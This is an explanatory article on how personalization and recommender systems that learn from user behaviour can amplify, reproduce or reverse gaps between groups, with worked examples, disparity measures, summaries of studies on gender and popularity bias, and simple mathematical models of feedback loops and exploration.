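# Bias Amplification in Personalization Systems That Learn from User Behaviour

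## How personalization systems learn from behaviour, and what bias amplification means

A personalization system is software that uses predictions about each person to choose what that person sees. Shopping, music and video services use such systems to recommend products, songs and films. Social media companies use them to order feeds, and advertising companies use them to choose who gets which advertisement. These systems base their predictions on past behaviour, meaning what people clicked, played or bought. But people can click only on what they are shown, and the system plays a large part in choosing that. This creates a feedback loop in which the system's output changes people's behaviour, and the record of that behaviour trains the next version of the system.

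Bias amplification occurs when the feedback loop between recommendations and user behaviour widens gaps between groups. For example, if a music service recommends women artists slightly less than listeners' own habits would suggest, and listeners then play them less, a system trained on those plays may recommend them even less. Under some conditions, however, the gap holds steady or shrinks.

### One turn of the loop

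A music app's catalogue can hold millions of songs, and running a large model on every one of them when a listener opens the app would take too long. Most services therefore work in two steps. *MELODI* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a lightweight first step, called candidate generation, that cuts millions of items to hundreds or thousands, and a richer model that then ranks this shortlist. A song that misses the shortlist cannot appear, however well the second model would have scored it.

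The second model gives each candidate a score. X (2026) has published a description of how its For You feed does this. The feed gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, then drops duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A neural network reads the user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts the probability of fifteen actions, from liking the post to reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

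score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones. This kind of goal, which rewards predicted clicks, replies or viewing time, is called an engagement objective. The choice of weights can change how posts are ranked. If a like had a weight of 1 and a reply had a weight of 10, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.20. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply would score 0.35 and rank higher. If likes and replies had equal weights, the order would be reversed.

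The system sorts the candidates by score and displays the top few. This determines each item's exposure, which is how often and how prominently people see it. The user plays one item, skips another and never scrolls down to the rest. The service logs these responses, and its engineers later retrain the model on the enlarged log. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides this process into three phases: collection (users produce data), learning (the data are used to train a model) and serving (the model's output reaches users).

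According to *TGR* (2026), a technical report from Tencent, companies have for a decade chained separate models for retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and reranking, but some now replace several of these stages with one generative model that produces the list of recommendations directly. These models still take users' recorded behaviour as input, so the feedback loop remains.

### Why the log is a biased sample

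Chen and colleagues call the data in a recommender's log observational rather than experimental, because the previous version of the system chose most of what people saw, and people then chose among those items for their own reasons. A statistician running an experiment to learn what people like would instead show them items at random and record their reactions.

The most basic distortion is exposure bias. If a user never sees a song, the system records no play, even if the user would have liked it. Position bias also distorts the data. People look at the first few entries in a list and tend to trust them, so a song ranked first gets plays it would not have got at rank nine. Ratings are skewed too, because users choose what to rate. When researchers asked people to rate randomly selected items, the scores were distributed differently from volunteered ratings, which lean towards things people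 like and towards the very good and the very bad. People also adjust their ratings to those already displayed.

Most services have few ratings, so they rely on implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as clicks, plays and purchases, read as a sign of preference. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a recommender for television shows from viewing records alone and described three problems with such data. The data contain no negative signal, since someone who did not watch a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. The positive signal is noisy because people buy gifts and fall asleep in front of the television. A high viewing count does not mean a strong preference, as a viewer may watch a favourite film once and a fairly good series every week.

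Their solution was to treat the number as a measure of confidence. If r is how many times a user watched a show, the model assumes that the user likes it when r is above zero and does not when r is zero, and it gives that assumption a weight of 1 + 40r. One complete viewing gets a weight of 41, two get 81, and a show the user never watched gets 1. So a missing record counts as weak evidence of dislike. For a show that few people have ever come across, almost all the evidence is of this weak negative kind. (X's feed is a partial exception to the missing negative signal, since it also records blocks, mutes and "not interested" clicks, though again only for posts that people saw.)

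### Collaborative filtering with four listeners

Collaborative filtering means predicting a person's taste from the behaviour of people with similar records. It needs no description of the songs, only the log. Here is a very small one, with invented listeners:

| | Song 1 | Song 2 | Song 3 | Song 4 | Song 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | played | played | – | – | – |
| Ben | played | played | played | – | – |
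| Cara | – | played | – | played | – |
| Dan | – | – | – | – | played |

To choose a song for Ana, the service can use a simple nearest-neighbour method from *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas, 2018) that is easy to calculate by hand. The similarity of two listeners is the number of songs both have played, divided by the number that at least one of them has played. Ana and Ben share two songs out of three, so their similarity is 2/3. Ana and Cara share one out of three, which gives 1/3, and Ana and Dan share none, which gives 0. With Ben and Cara as Ana's two neighbours, a song's score is the total similarity to Ana of the neighbours who played it, divided by the total for both neighbours. Song 3 scores 0.67, Song 4 scores 0.33 and Song 5 scores 0, so the service recommends Song 3.

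Now suppose Ana plays Song 3. The dash in her row becomes "played", just as it would if she had found the song herself. Song 3's score for Cara then rises from 0.43 to 1.00, because both of Cara's nearest neighbours, Ana and Ben, have now played it. The recommendation Ana accepted has become evidence for recommending the song to Cara. Song 5 still scores zero for Ana because nobody with a record like hers has played it. The method therefore never offers it to her and she never plays it, although nothing in the log suggests she would dislike it.

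Commercial systems use larger versions of the same idea. In matrix factorization, for instance, the model learns a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers for each user and each item. It predicts a user's score for an item by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The model still learns these numbers from the log. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that such a model inherits any imbalances in the interaction data.

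The system can find out whether Ana likes Song 5 by playing it to her. Exploration means deliberately showing users items the system is unsure about, in order to learn about them. The crudest form replaces a small fraction of recommendations with random ones. This yields data that the system's earlier choices have not shaped, but users get worse recommendations in the meantime and the company may earn less.

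### Three different skews, one word

Chen and colleagues complain that researchers use "bias" vaguely and inconsistently. The word is used for at least three things, which need different remedies.

There may be a skew in society. If record labels have signed fewer women, a catalogue will contain fewer songs by women before any software touches it. There may be a skew in the data, where the log misrepresents what people would choose if they knew the whole catalogue. Exposure bias and position bias are of this sort. And there may be a skew that the system adds, so that its recommendations are more lopsided than the log it learned from. The standard example is popularity bias, the tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' interest in them warrants. (Engineers also speak of "inductive bias", the assumptions a model needs in order to generalize at all, and that is no fault.)

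The skews are distinct in theory but hard to tell apart in a running service, because any skew the system adds one month affects what people play, and those plays carry it into the next month's data. Unless the service has recorded which plays followed a recommendation, nobody can trace a skew in the log back to its cause.

Not every skew is objectionable. Tsintzou and colleagues note that people expect gender differences in clothing recommendations but object to them in job postings.

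A personalization system can reproduce, amplify or entrench a gap between groups. Suppose women artists get 30% of plays on a service. A system that gives them 30% of recommendations reproduces the gap, while one that gives them 20% amplifies it. Entrenchment is less obvious. It happens if, for example, women's share of plays stays at 30% for five years when listeners left to themselves would have moved to 40%. The gap hasn't grown since the earlier date, but women's share is ten points lower than it would have been under organic use, which is consumption that users start themselves, for example by search.

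Bias can disadvantage users or creators. Users are worse off when the system predicts their tastes less accurately than other people's. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which people who get poor recommendations engage less and generate less data, so the predictions for them stay poor. Users can also miss opportunities, for example when a job advertisement never reaches them. Creators mostly lose exposure, and with it income and the chance of finding an audience. Items such as niche or new songs can also lose exposure, whoever made them. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in exposure, accuracy or opportunity.

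Ranking turns a small difference in the probability that a song will be played into a large difference in exposure. If the system correctly predicts that a listener will play one song with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.50, the first gets the top slot every time. More accurate prediction therefore may not narrow the gap in exposure.

### Measuring a gap

The simplest measure compares what went in with what came out:

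share ratio = group's share of recommendations / group's share of past use

The share ratio is a category's share of recommendations divided by its share of past plays. For a category with 30% of past plays and 20% of recommendations, it is 20/30, or 0.67. Tsintzou and colleagues define a related measure, "bias disparity", that many later papers use. They divide the category's share of a user group's past choices by its share of the catalogue, so a value of 1 means that the group picks from the category as often as random choice would. They do the same for the recommendations, and bias disparity is the relative change from the first value to the second. The catalogue share cancels out, so bias disparity equals the share ratio minus one, here −0.33. *Crank up the volume* (2019) interprets a value near zero as the system reflecting users' preferences, a value above zero as amplifying their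 preference for the category, and a value below zero as dampening it. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) applies the measure to the gender of musicians.

A recommender system can reverse a bias as well as amplify it. Tsintzou and colleagues ran their nearest-neighbour method on the action and romance films in MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. Men chose romance at 0.58 times the random rate, and the method recommended it to them at 0.28 times that random rate, amplifying their preference for action. Women chose romance at 1.03 times the random rate, but the method recommended it to them at 0.85 times, turning a very slight lean towards romance into a lean towards action. Mansoury and Burke (2019), in *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation*, likewise allow that an algorithm may amplify or reverse a bias in the data.

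The ratio depends on which group's figure a paper reports. If one group's share falls from 30% to 20%, the other's rises from 70% to 80%. The same ten-point shift is a loss of a third for the first group (a ratio of 0.67) and a gain of a seventh for the second (1.14).

A group's share of recommendations also doesn't account for position. De Pasquale and colleagues measure exposure by adding up the slots a group occupies, each weighted by the chance that someone looks at it. For example, a group with two slots in a list of ten has 20% of the recommendations. If visibility is proportional to 1/rank, the group gets 7% of the exposure when it has the last two slots and 51% when it has the first two.

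The Gini coefficient measures concentration across all items or creators, with no groups involved. It is 0 when everything gets an equal share and near 1 when a few take almost all. For n items with plays x₁ to xₙ and an average of x̄,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The five songs in the table have 2, 3, 1, 1 and 1 plays, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. After Ana plays Song 3, it falls to 0.22. By this measure the loop has made plays more equal, because Song 3 caught up with Song 1, although Songs 4 and 5 gained nothing. If Songs 4 and 5 were the only ones by women, women's share of plays would have dropped from 25% to 22%. Concentration and group disparity can move in opposite directions, so a study of one isn't evidence about the other.

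For users, the usual measure is an accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = accuracy for group A − accuracy for group B

Accuracy here may be the fraction of the top ten recommendations that a person went on to use. If accuracy is 0.3 for men and 0.2 for women, the gap is 0.1. Researchers usually compute accuracy from the log, which has all the defects described above. For example, a good song recommendation counts as a miss if the user never came across the song. One correction weights each record by the inverse of its chance of getting into the log, so an event with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. This works if researchers know those chances, but often they are guessing.

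### Amplified compared with what?

The share ratio of 0.67 uses past plays as the baseline, and a different baseline could change whether the system looks biased. Suppose women made 15% of the songs in the catalogue and are 50% of the population. Either share could also serve as the baseline.

| What counts as an equal share | Past plays (30%) relative to it | Recommendations (20%) relative to it | What the system did to the gap |
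|---|---|---|---|
| Past plays: 30% | 1.00 | 0.67 | opened one |
| Catalogue: 15% | 2.00 | 1.33 | narrowed it |
| Population: 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | widened it |

The system is the same in every row. If an equal share means one that matches the catalogue, women were getting twice their share and the recommender moved them closer to parity. If it means one that matches the population, women were already getting less than their share and the recommender widened the gap. The bias disparity is −0.33 either way, so it is impossible to tell from that figure alone whether a gap grew.

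Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that amplification is not a well-defined measure for most recommenders. Many definitions of amplified content, they argue, mean only that the system showed it. If the baseline is the content's share of the catalogue, someone who floods a service with spam increases that share, and so can lower the spam's measured amplification even as more people see it. A chronological feed is a plausible baseline for Twitter, which began as one, but makes little sense for Netflix or Spotify.

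That objection holds for the word on its own, but it applies less to a claim such as "the group's share of recommendations is ten points below its share of past plays", which anyone with the data can check. Amplification in this narrower sense means that a disparity has grown beyond a stated baseline, such as the disparity in the training data, in use without recommendations, or at an earlier date. People who agree on every number may still disagree about whether the baseline is fair.

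### What each kind of study can establish

Researchers study these questions in very different ways. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts 144 articles by whether the data came from real users or a simulation, and whether the researchers compared groups that got different recommendations.

In tests on recorded data, researchers train a recommender on an old log and inspect its output. They can change one part of the setup and hold the rest fixed, which helps trace a disparity to a design choice. But nobody responds to the new recommendations, so these tests cover at most one pass from data to output. Mathematical models include the feedback from users' responses, and they establish what follows from their assumptions about how people respond. Simulations do the same for systems too complicated to solve on paper.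 Other researchers can rerun them, but the results depend on assumptions about behaviour that may not hold for real users.

Randomized experiments give the best evidence of cause. A service shows personalized recommendations to one group of users and something else to another, then compares the groups. But the groups influence each other, as Pappalardo and colleagues explain. If the first group makes a song popular, the second hears about it too. And when clicks from both groups train the same model, any feedback effect that works through retraining reaches both groups, so the comparison misses it.

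Outsiders can audit a personalization system without the company's permission. The Wall Street Journal, for example, ran 100 automated TikTok accounts, each set to watch only certain topics. Such accounts can reveal what a system shows in response to a given pattern of behaviour, but Stray and colleagues object that automated accounts do not behave like real users. Panels of volunteers who share their browsing data capture real behaviour, but it is hard to separate the system's influence from the volunteers' own tastes.

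Long-term records of a deployed service come closest to showing bias amplification directly, because they cover real people and many rounds of retraining. But over those years the catalogue also grows, the audience changes and engineers rewrite the ranking code, so a widening gap in the records may have causes other than the feedback loop.

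## Tests on recorded data: how features, objectives and training data create disparities

When researchers train several models on the same log, the models share the same catalogue and audience. If one model predicts women's tastes less accurately than another, the difference cannot come from the catalogue or the audience.

In *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021) ran a typical test on listening histories from Last.fm, a website that logs what its members play. They split 19,972 listeners into five groups, trained each model on three of them, tuned its settings on the fourth and tested it on the fifth. For each listener in the test group, they gave the model 80% of the tracks that person had played and asked for ten recommendations. Accuracy rose with the number of hidden tracks, from the other 20%, that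 appeared among the ten. They rotated the groups until everyone had been in the test group once, then averaged the scores for men and women separately.

Developers choose a model's features, training objective and training data, and any of these choices can create disparities.

### Why deleting the gender field may not help

Deleting the gender field can fail to prevent gender bias because other features may carry the same information. Such features are called proxies. In a segregated city, a postcode is a proxy for race. In a personalization system, a person's record of plays or purchases can be a proxy for any trait that correlates with taste.

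Weak proxies add up. Suppose 30% of a service's listeners are women, and 40% of women but only 10% of men have played a certain song. Someone who has played it is a woman with probability

0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.63

Suppose there are three such songs and that, among women and among men, playing one doesn't change the probability of playing the others. A listener who has played all three is a woman with probability 0.96. Real listening records often contain a hundred songs or more. This can happen without any developer intending it, because a model trained to predict plays will use whatever patterns help, and some of those patterns correlate with gender.

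Basic collaborative filtering has no gender field to delete, so any gender pattern in its output must come from the behaviour in the log. Ekstrand and Kluver (2018), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, looked for such a pattern in three public logs, from Amazon, the social network Goodreads and the BookCrossing reading community. They linked the books to library records of authors' gender but kept those records away from the recommenders, which had only a table of who had read or rated what. From each log they drew 1,000 readers with at least five books by authors of known gender. They generated 50 recommendations for each reader and fitted this equation, with an error term for the remaining variation:

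log-odds(women's share of recommendations) = b + s × log-odds(women's share of the reader's record)

The log-odds of a share p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for an even split. If b = 0 and s = 1, a reader's leaning passes into the recommendations unchanged. If s = 0, the gender balance of a reader's history doesn't affect the balance of their recommendations. For most models trained on implicit feedback, s was above 0.5. With s = 0.5 and b = 0, a reader whose history is 80% books by women would get recommendations that are 67% books by women, and a reader at 20% would get 33%. The models passed on much of each reader's leaning without any data on gender. These figures come from the preprint. In the peer-reviewed version, Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) likewise conclude that common algorithms pass on at least some of a reader's leaning.

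The test shows that a gender pattern can persist even when a model has no gender field. It doesn't establish that the models inferred which authors were women, because genre could produce the same pattern. Someone who reads romances will get more romances, and women write most of them. An author who loses readers this way is affected equally whether the cause is gender or genre. The test also doesn't compare a model with a gender field to the same model without one.

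Deleting gender data also makes a gender gap impossible to measure. Ekstrand and Kluver had to reconstruct book authors' genders from library catalogues. They could establish the author's gender for only about 35% of the Goodreads books, and they don't know whether the rest have the same gender balance.

### Averages and minorities

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Usually the loss is an average over all users or all records, so each group counts in proportion to its size:

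average loss = (A's share × loss for A) + (B's share × loss for B)

In the Last.fm sample, 22% of listeners were women. They had played fewer tracks than men, 101 on average against 153, so they supplied only about 16% of the listener-track pairs. Suppose a change to the model lowers its error by 0.01 for men and raises it by 0.05 for women. In an average over pairs, the men's lower error subtracts 0.84 × 0.01 = 0.0084 and the women's higher error adds 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.0080. The average error falls, so training favours the change even though it hurts women five times as much as it helps men.

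This requires that the two groups' tastes differ in ways the model can't fit at the same time. If men and women liked the same songs for the same reasons, the men's data would improve the predictions for women too. Melchiorre and colleagues mention earlier tests in which differences in accuracy between groups did not necessarily correspond to differences in group size.

Prediction error can also differ between groups of equal size. Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, scored Last.fm users by how much their listening overlapped with all users' combined listening. They took the 1,000 users with the least mainstream tastes, 1,000 around the median and the 1,000 with the most mainstream tastes. Their models predicted how much each person listened to an artist, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table gives the average error, so lower is better.

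| Model | Least mainstream | Middle | Most mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages for the user and the artist | 43.0 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 49.8 | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| Nearest neighbours plus averages | 46.6 | 37.6 | 43.3 |
| Matrix factorization | 38.5 | 30.6 | 37.3 |

Every model did worst for people with the least mainstream tastes, and group size cannot explain this. However, much of the variation in the table may be unrelated to taste. The middle group did best by a wide margin, which Kowald and colleagues attribute to its longer records, with 715 artists per person against around 500 in the other two groups. Comparing the least and most mainstream groups is fairer because their records are of similar length. The least mainstream listeners had errors 3% to 8% higher than the most mainstream, a statistically significant but modest difference.

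The evidence is mixed on whether these listeners got poor predictions because the models favoured popular artists. Kowald and colleagues compared the average popularity of the recommended artists with that of the artists already in each person's record. Most models recommended more popular artists, but the increase was about the same for all three groups. An earlier study of films, which Kowald and colleagues were trying to reproduce, had found the largest increase among viewers with niche tastes. Kowald and colleagues suspect that the number of items affects the result, since their log had 352,805 artists and the film data only 3,900 films.

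Unusual tastes do not always lead to poor recommendations. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) summarizes a follow-up study in which fans of ambient music got more accurate recommendations than mainstream listeners, while fans of harder music got the least accurate.

Popularity bias can also differ by gender. Lesota, Melchiorre and Brandl (2021) ran seven algorithms on Last.fm data in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* and found that most intensified popularity bias for women. The algorithms with less popularity bias were not necessarily less accurate. In the test by Kowald and colleagues, matrix factorization had the lowest error and the least popularity bias of the personalized models.

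### Treating unseen items as disliked

Developers also have to decide how the objective should treat songs a person has never played. Melchiorre and colleagues followed the common practice of coding them as 0. One of the algorithms they tested, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, instead learns to score played tracks above unplayed ones, but this also treats the absence of a play as a sign of weaker interest. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that models trained on such logs can systematically underestimate the appeal of niche items, items that minority users like, and creators who have had little exposure.

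Suppose Songs A and B would each appeal to half of all listeners, and that people who come across a song play it if they like it. If 80% of listeners have come across A and 5% have come across B, then 40% have played A and 2.5% have played B. A model that counts every missing play as a dislike will estimate that 16 times as many listeners like A as like B, when the true numbers are equal.

The confidence weights of Hu and colleagues, 41 for one play and 1 for a missing one, reduce this error. If the model could learn only one number per song, the number with the smallest weighted squared error would be the weighted average

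41f / (41f + 1 − f)

where f is the fraction of listeners who have played the song. That gives 0.96 for A and 0.51 for B. The ratio has fallen from 16 to less than 2. But A still ranks first, although the two songs are equally appealing and differ only in how many people have come across them.

The effect of an objective also depends on which behaviour it rewards. Researchers can't tell from an old log how people would have reacted to a feed that gave replies more weight than likes, so the best evidence on engagement objectives comes from live experiments.

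### Too few dimensions

Matrix factorization represents each user and item as a list of numbers. The developer chooses the length of these lists, which is called the number of dimensions. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, argue that a small number of dimensions contributes to popularity bias.

In the extreme case, each user and each song is described by a single number, and a song's score is the user's number times the song's number. Every user with a positive number then gets the songs in the same order, and every user with a negative number gets the reverse order. Ohsaka and Togashi say that in practice these two rankings are the popularity chart and its reverse.

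If a model describes each song and each user with two numbers, each song is a point on a plane and each user is an arrow from the centre. A song scores higher the further it lies in the arrow's direction. As the arrow turns, two songs swap places in the ranking when the arrow is at right angles to the line joining them. Four songs make six pairs, which give six dividing lines through the centre and at most 12 sectors. Users whose arrows lie in the same sector get the same ranking. Four songs can be ordered in 24 ways, so the model cannot give any user at least half of those orders, whatever the user's taste. For n items and d dimensions, Ohsaka and Togashi prove that a model can produce at most n^(2d) complete rankings, a limit that rises exponentially with d.

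Ohsaka and Togashi also suggest why popular items gain from this. Most people prefer certain hits to certain obscure songs, so the users' arrows point in directions that rank those hits higher. Any song in a particular cone around the hits must then also outrank the obscure songs for all of these users. The cone grows with the number of hits or obscure songs. Extra dimensions increase the number of possible rankings, but they conclude that developers may be unable to eliminate popularity bias completely.

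To test this, the researchers trained matrix factorization models of different sizes on film ratings from MovieLens, listening data from the Million Song Dataset and product ratings from the website Epinions. The models had 64 to 4,096 dimensions for films and songs, and 8 to 512 for the smaller Epinions catalogue. In all three datasets, the models with the fewest dimensions recommended much more popular items. For films and Epinions, where the researchers also measured coverage and concentration, models with more dimensions could include more of the catalogue in their recommendations and spread exposure more evenly. For films, however, popularity bias was lowest at 512 dimensions, while accuracy improved up to about 1,024.

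Most importantly for practice, some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in how much of the catalogue they recommended. A developer who looks only at accuracy and computing requirements would reasonably pick the smaller model and never notice the difference. De Pasquale and colleagues give a typical length of 20 to 100 numbers, which is at or below the bottom of the range that Ohsaka and Togashi tried for films and songs. Ohsaka and Togashi's results concern concentration among items, however, and don't establish which groups of creators lose out.

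### Ratings or behaviour

Ekstrand and Kluver trained models on each log in two ways. One used every recorded interaction but ignored the rating values, and the other used only the ratings. The table compares the average share of books by women in readers' records with the share in the recommendations, which is given as a range from the lowest model to the highest.

| Log | All interactions: record | All interactions: recommendations | Ratings: record | Ratings: recommendations |
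|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 39% | 37–40% | 39% | 33–38% |
| BookCrossing | 41% | 39–45% | 41% | 39–43% |
| Goodreads | 45% | 42–49% | 45% | 36–40% |

Recommendations based on implicit feedback had roughly the same balance of male and female authors as the readers' records, though some models gave women a larger share. Recommendations based on ratings leaned towards men on Amazon and Goodreads. They also matched the balance in individual readers' records less closely, and a reader with an evenly balanced record would typically get more books by men than by women.

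Many of the ratings models barely worked, so this is a weak argument for using implicit feedback. Ekstrand and Kluver hid one book from each test reader and scored a model by 1 divided by the position at which that book appeared, averaged over readers. On Goodreads, the method based on similar readers scored 0.106 with all interactions and 0.00007 with ratings. A matrix factorization model left out of the table failed even more plainly on BookCrossing ratings, filling 50,000 recommendation slots with only 69 different books, 29% of them by women on average. When a model gives everyone nearly the same list, everyone gets that list's gender balance. The lean towards men may therefore come from models that failed to personalize, and a better model trained on the same ratings might not show it.

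Whether a gap has grown depends on the baseline here too. Women wrote 23% of the books in the Library of Congress whose author's gender is known, and every model in the table gave women a larger share than that.

### Thin records

A small group may get worse predictions because it counts for little in the average loss, or because there is little data on each of its members. After finding significant differences in accuracy between men and women, Melchiorre and colleagues copied women's listening histories in the training data until there were as many women as men, then retrained the models. This helps to separate the two explanations, because copying gives women more weight without adding any information about what they like.

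The gaps shrank only slightly, although the copying would have raised women's share of the listener–track pairs from 16% to about 40%. That share would still have been below half because women's records were shorter. If women's low numbers had been the main problem, the gaps should have shrunk more. The rest of the gap could come from thin records or from tastes that are harder to predict, and this experiment doesn't show which.

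Thin records also affect the test. The average woman had about 20 hidden tracks for the model to find, and the average man about 31. Ten recommendations are likely to include more correct answers when there are more to find, which would raise the scores for men even if the model captured both groups' tastes equally well.

### The period the data cover

Older records add information about users with little recorded activity, but they also preserve old habits. In *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025) trained the same algorithms on successive two-year stretches of the Goodreads log and tested them each time on the following two months. Books by women rose from about 30% of the books people read or rated in the early years to just over half by 2011. Their share of recommendations also rose, but at a different pace for each algorithm. A method based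 on similar books showed the steadiest rise, while Bayesian Personalized Ranking changed less. The same algorithm can therefore look better or worse depending on which years a researcher chooses.

Vaez Barenji and colleagues kept the window at two years, so they didn't test the effect of its length. If a group's share of reading rises by five points a year and the total amount of reading stays constant, the group's average share is five points below its current share over a two-year window and 15 points below over a six-year window. The gap is smaller on a growing site, because recent years contribute more records.

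Results may also not carry over from one kind of product to another. Vaez Barenji and colleagues compared how evenly two of their algorithms spread exposure among books, and the algorithms ranked in a different order than in an earlier study of films.

### Recommenders built on language models

The studies of matrix factorization and nearest neighbours cover older recommenders. Some newer ones use a large language model, which can recommend films to someone with no viewing record by using associations from its training text, data that the service never collected. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, two openly available model families, to recommend music, films and colleges from only cues such as a person's age, gender or language. They found gender and cultural stereotypes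 in all three kinds of recommendation, and fairness did not simply rise or fall with model size. A disparity can therefore be present before the service has logged any clicks. Stereotyped college recommendations are more worrying than stereotyped playlists because they could affect someone's education.

A record of the person's tastes does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave models from six open families a fixed history of up to 20 books, films or games and asked for ten recommendations. They then changed one sentence, for example from "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man", and asked again. This measures what a model does with a trait when it also has good evidence of the person's tastes. It doesn't test proxies, because the prompt states the trait.

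The score for the difference between the two lists ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common, and differences in the top places count more. Most scores were between 0.40 and 0.98. Changing the user's race had the largest effect. With the model Mistral-7B, it produced a score of 0.98 for films, so almost the whole list changed.

A list can differ without being worse, so Lu and colleagues also checked how well each list matched the genres in the person's history. The largest gap between two versions of a prompt, for race and books, was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it varied widely, with a reported margin of ±0.28. Language models are also sensitive to wording in general, so the scores are most informative when compared with the effect of changing an irrelevant sentence.

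In the same study, Lu and colleagues found that suppressing a trait inside a model does not guarantee more equal output, a result that bears on deletion. When they changed the trait, how much the model's internal activity changed was only weakly related to how much the recommendations changed, with a correlation that rarely exceeded 0.22. They then adjusted the activity directly to shrink the model's internal response to the trait. In the best case this reduced the internal difference by a factor of eight, yet the recommendations diverged more in every condition they tested.

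### One pass over old data

Most of these tests make only one pass over the log, so they can show that recommendations are more skewed than the log but not that the skew is growing. Some papers' wording can obscure this. For example, Melchiorre and colleagues say that a model "compounds" an imbalance if men are 80% of users and account for 85% of the total accuracy score, but this compares two shares at one moment, without a feedback loop.

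Public algorithms may also behave differently from the services people use. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) used simulated listeners to test Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. By one measure of popularity, all three services recommended slightly less popular artists than those the listeners started with. By another, only YouTube Music favoured popular artists, and only slightly. These differences were small compared with those in the study's own offline models. A skew in an offline test is evidence about a design choice, but it may not appear in a commercial service that combines that choice with many others.

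Testing a model for only one round can favour a design that does worse in later rounds. Ohsaka and Togashi point out that standard academic tests simulate only the first round of a process that companies repeat. They extended the test by hiding half of each user's record, revealing a hidden item only when the model recommended it, and retraining on the enlarged log. On the film data, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than a model with 64 in the first round, but better in later rounds because they had collected data on more of the catalogue.

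## Mathematical models of when a feedback loop widens a gap

Anyone who tests a recommender over several rounds, as Ohsaka and Togashi did, must assume something about how people respond. A mathematical model expresses such an assumption as an equation, so researchers can calculate its effects over many rounds. In most of the models below, the result depends on how strongly the system responds to a lead in the logged data and how much of the new data comes from outside the loop.

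### Two equally appealing groups

The following model is an illustration and does not describe any real service. A music service has two groups of songs, A and B, which listeners like equally. Group A happens to have a share s = 0.60 of the logged clicks. In the next round, the service gives A this share of the exposure:

next share = s^k / (s^k + (1 − s)^k)

The number k sets how strongly exposure responds to past clicks. Because listeners like both groups equally, A's share of new clicks equals its share of exposure. The service then retrains on the new clicks, and the cycle repeats.

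| k | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

The pattern is easier to see in the odds, which are A's clicks divided by B's. They start at 60/40 = 1.5, and each round raises them to the power k. With k = 2, they go from 1.5 to 2.25, then 5.1, then 25.6. With k = 0.5, each round takes the square root, which brings the odds closer to 1. The songs and listeners are the same in every row, but the gap widens if k is above 1, holds steady if k is 1 and shrinks if k is below 1.

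A service that gives each group exposure in proportion to its clicks has k = 1. Reserving the best slots for the leading songs raises k, and showing only the leading group makes k infinite. A rule that guarantees variety lowers k.

Most services also keep their old data, which slows the loop down. If the log already held ten rounds' worth of clicks, 60% of them for A, ten more rounds with k = 2 would raise A's share of the log only to 68%. A's share still grows, but someone who watched for a few rounds might not notice.

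People who worry about bias amplification are often thinking of a different case, in which the groups start level and the system slightly favours one of them. Suppose the system multiplies A's odds by 1.05 in every round. The effect then depends heavily on k. With k = 1, the small advantages compound, and A has 73% of clicks after 20 rounds. With k = 0.5, each round undoes part of the advantage built up so far, and A's share levels off at about 52%.

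### Random exposure and organic use

Now suppose the service explores by dividing a fraction e of its exposure evenly between the groups at random:

next share = (1 − e) × s^k / (s^k + (1 − s)^k) + e/2

When A's share of clicks is one point above 50%, its share of personalized exposure is about k points above 50%. Only a fraction 1 − e of exposure is personalized, so A's overall share of exposure is about (1 − e)k points above 50%. If (1 − e)k is below 1, a small lead shrinks and equal shares are stable. If it is above 1, the lead grows until it reaches a new resting point. For k = 2 and e up to one half, that point works out at 1/2 + √(1 − 2e)/2:

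| Random exposure (e) | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share in the long run | 100% | 97% | 95% | 89% | 72% | 50% |

A little exploration keeps group B from disappearing but leaves most of the gap in place. To restore equality when k = 2, the service would have to choose half of its recommendations at random, which listeners would probably notice. When k = 1.1, it would only have to choose a little over 9% at random.

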